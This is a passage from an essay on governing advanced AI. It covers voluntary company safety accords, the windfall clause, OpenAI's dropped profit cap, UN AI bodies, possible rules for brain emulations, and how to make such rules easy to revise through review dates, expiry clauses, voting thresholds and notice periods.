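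The American government has so far relied on promises as well. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding.

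### Sharing wealth and power in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company that promised a fifth of its annual profit above $1 trillion would owe $200 billion on a profit of $2 trillion, or about $24 for each person on Earth. On a profit of $20 trillion, it would owe about $460 per person. The main reason to ask for the promise early is that it costs companies almost nothing to make while such profits look unlikely. No leading company is known to have signed such a commitment.

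OpenAI tried a version of this. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit that controlled it. In October 2025, when such returns seemed more plausible, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company. That stake may become very valuable, but the public no longer has a claim on everything above a fixed return. A promise that outsiders can enforce in court would be harder to renegotiate.

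Even less exists between countries. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. By early October, however, President Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline might prevent a misunderstanding, but it wouldn't settle how countries divide future power. If one country pulls ahead before they reach an agreement, the weaker side will also get worse terms.

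### Rules for minds that do not exist yet

For brain emulations, almost nothing exists. No country has a working system for licensing copies, counting their votes or protecting them from abuse.

A few scattered measures exist for AI systems. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. In 2025 Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, and promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models. Nobody knows whether these models can suffer. The company can change both policies at any time.

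The cost of waiting differs a lot between the possible rules:

- **Copying.** Legislators could already attach a condition to benefits for dependants, so that whoever makes a software copy must provide for it. Once copying began, such a rule could easily come too late.
- **Votes.** With no good way yet to count copies, legislators would do better to fund research and keep today's electoral rolls for now. They do have to settle the matter before copies can vote on it.
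- **Ownership.** If someone made an emulation tomorrow, the law would probably treat it as software that belongs to somebody. Waiting would therefore leave a particular rule in place, and it could be a terrible one for an emulated person.
- **Abuse.** A ban on torturing emulations would have no industry to oppose it today. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, slave owners had enough influence to obtain £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's government spending. The people they had enslaved received nothing.

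### International bodies

The UN has two new bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to talk, and the General Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both exclude military AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, including the United States, voted against.

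National AI institutes have their own network, which started in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but not China. The members compare methods for testing AI models and have run joint tests. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Governments could set these bodies up quickly partly because none of them can enter a data centre or order a company to stop. The panel's members were appointed 17 months after the UN agreed in principle to create it, while the treaties examined earlier typically took 13 years. The panel could still make later treaties easier to reach if rivals came to trust its account of what AI can do.

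### Urgent and patient reform

Some of these proposals can be delayed more safely than others. Barrett and Schmidt's *Longtermist political philosophy* makes two distinctions that help to separate them. Targeted reform addresses a specific threat or goal, while broad reform tries to improve institutions in general. Urgent reform aims for changes that can be made as soon as possible, while patient reform aims for good institutions even if they take a long time to achieve.

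| | Urgent | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | A register of AI chips, or a condition on benefits for copies | A fair way to count the votes of minds that split and merge |
| **Broad** | Training officials to understand AI | Institutions that test new rules on a small scale and learn from the results |

Barrett and Schmidt think targeted reform makes more sense when people are confident about what would help, and urgent reform makes more sense when the present has unusual influence over the future. They recommend work on all four combinations of targeted or broad and urgent or patient reform. In a later version of the paper, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) suggest that patient reformers might do best to make institutions "better at getting better", since we predict the distant future so badly.

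### Making errors cheaper

Two common ways to correct a rule are easy to confuse. A review date obliges people to look at the rule again, but it stays in force unless they change it. An expiry clause ends the rule unless they renew it. Suppose a rule comes up for a decision three times before anyone needs it, with these invented chances of surviving each decision:

| | Good rule survives each time | Good rule survives all three | Bad rule survives each time | Bad rule survives all three |
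|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review date | 95% | 86% | 70% | 34% |
| Expiry clause | 80% | 51% | 40% | 6% |

The expiry clause removes most bad rules but also loses half the good ones. If a bad rule would do as much harm as a good one does good, the review date is better unless the rule is more likely than not to be bad. If a bad rule would do ten times as much harm, the expiry clause is better when the chance that the rule is bad exceeds about 11%. Reporting requirements therefore suit review dates, while powers to search or shut down data centres suit expiry clauses. However, a rule with an expiry clause may come up for renewal when relations are poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

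Voting rules also affect how easily mistakes can be corrected. If each of 128 countries had an independent 95% chance of accepting a sensible amendment, the chance of unanimous acceptance would be about 0.14%, whereas a two-thirds majority would be almost certain. Real governments influence one another, so unanimity is somewhat more likely than in this example. But a country that expects to be outvoted may refuse to join, so majority voting works best for technical limits within an agreed purpose, like the schedule of cuts under the Montreal Protocol.

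An institution can also start with weak powers and gain stronger ones only when a specified event occurs. Anthropic's experience suggests that an unclear test result should trigger a modest step, such as more testing or outside review, and that someone other than the developer should decide whether the trigger has occurred. Otherwise the developer has to either adopt a burdensome safeguard or interpret the evidence in a way that avoids it.

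Separating monitoring from enforcement limits the damage an institution can do if it goes wrong. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not. Its monitoring network has operated for decades anyway and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The network could not punish North Korea, which is a serious weakness, but this lack of power also gives governments little reason to fear the network. A similar body for AI chips could publish what it found and leave any penalties to governments.

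### Easy to revise, easy to abandon

Most of these features make a rule easier to change, and therefore easier to drop under pressure. Anthropic (2026) lists four more revisions of its scaling policy between the February rewrite and July. Some flexibility was necessary, since AI models were mostly chat programs in 2023 and now act on their own. But the version that dropped the pause took effect the day Anthropic announced it, so legislators and rivals had no time to respond.

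A notice period would help with this. If a company had to give six months' notice before dropping a safeguard, it could still correct a mistake, and others would have time to object, pass a law or prepare for the risk. Notice is less useful if AI capabilities change completely within six months. It also works only if a regulator or contract can hold the company to it.

Gregory and Maheshwari argue that institutions designed to protect future generations are incompatible with democracy if they are put beyond voters' control, for example through expert vetoes or a requirement for a 90% majority. An early institution for AI would be especially hard to defend if it were made this hard to change, because its founders would be guessing which rules were needed.

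Rules can be easier to change in one direction than in the other. Loosening a safety standard too soon is usually the worse error, so a simple majority might be enough to tighten it, while relaxing it would take a larger one. With a power to search computers, the worse error is letting it grow, so legislators should find it easier to remove than to extend. An inspectorate would need both arrangements, since it would enforce safety standards by searching computers.
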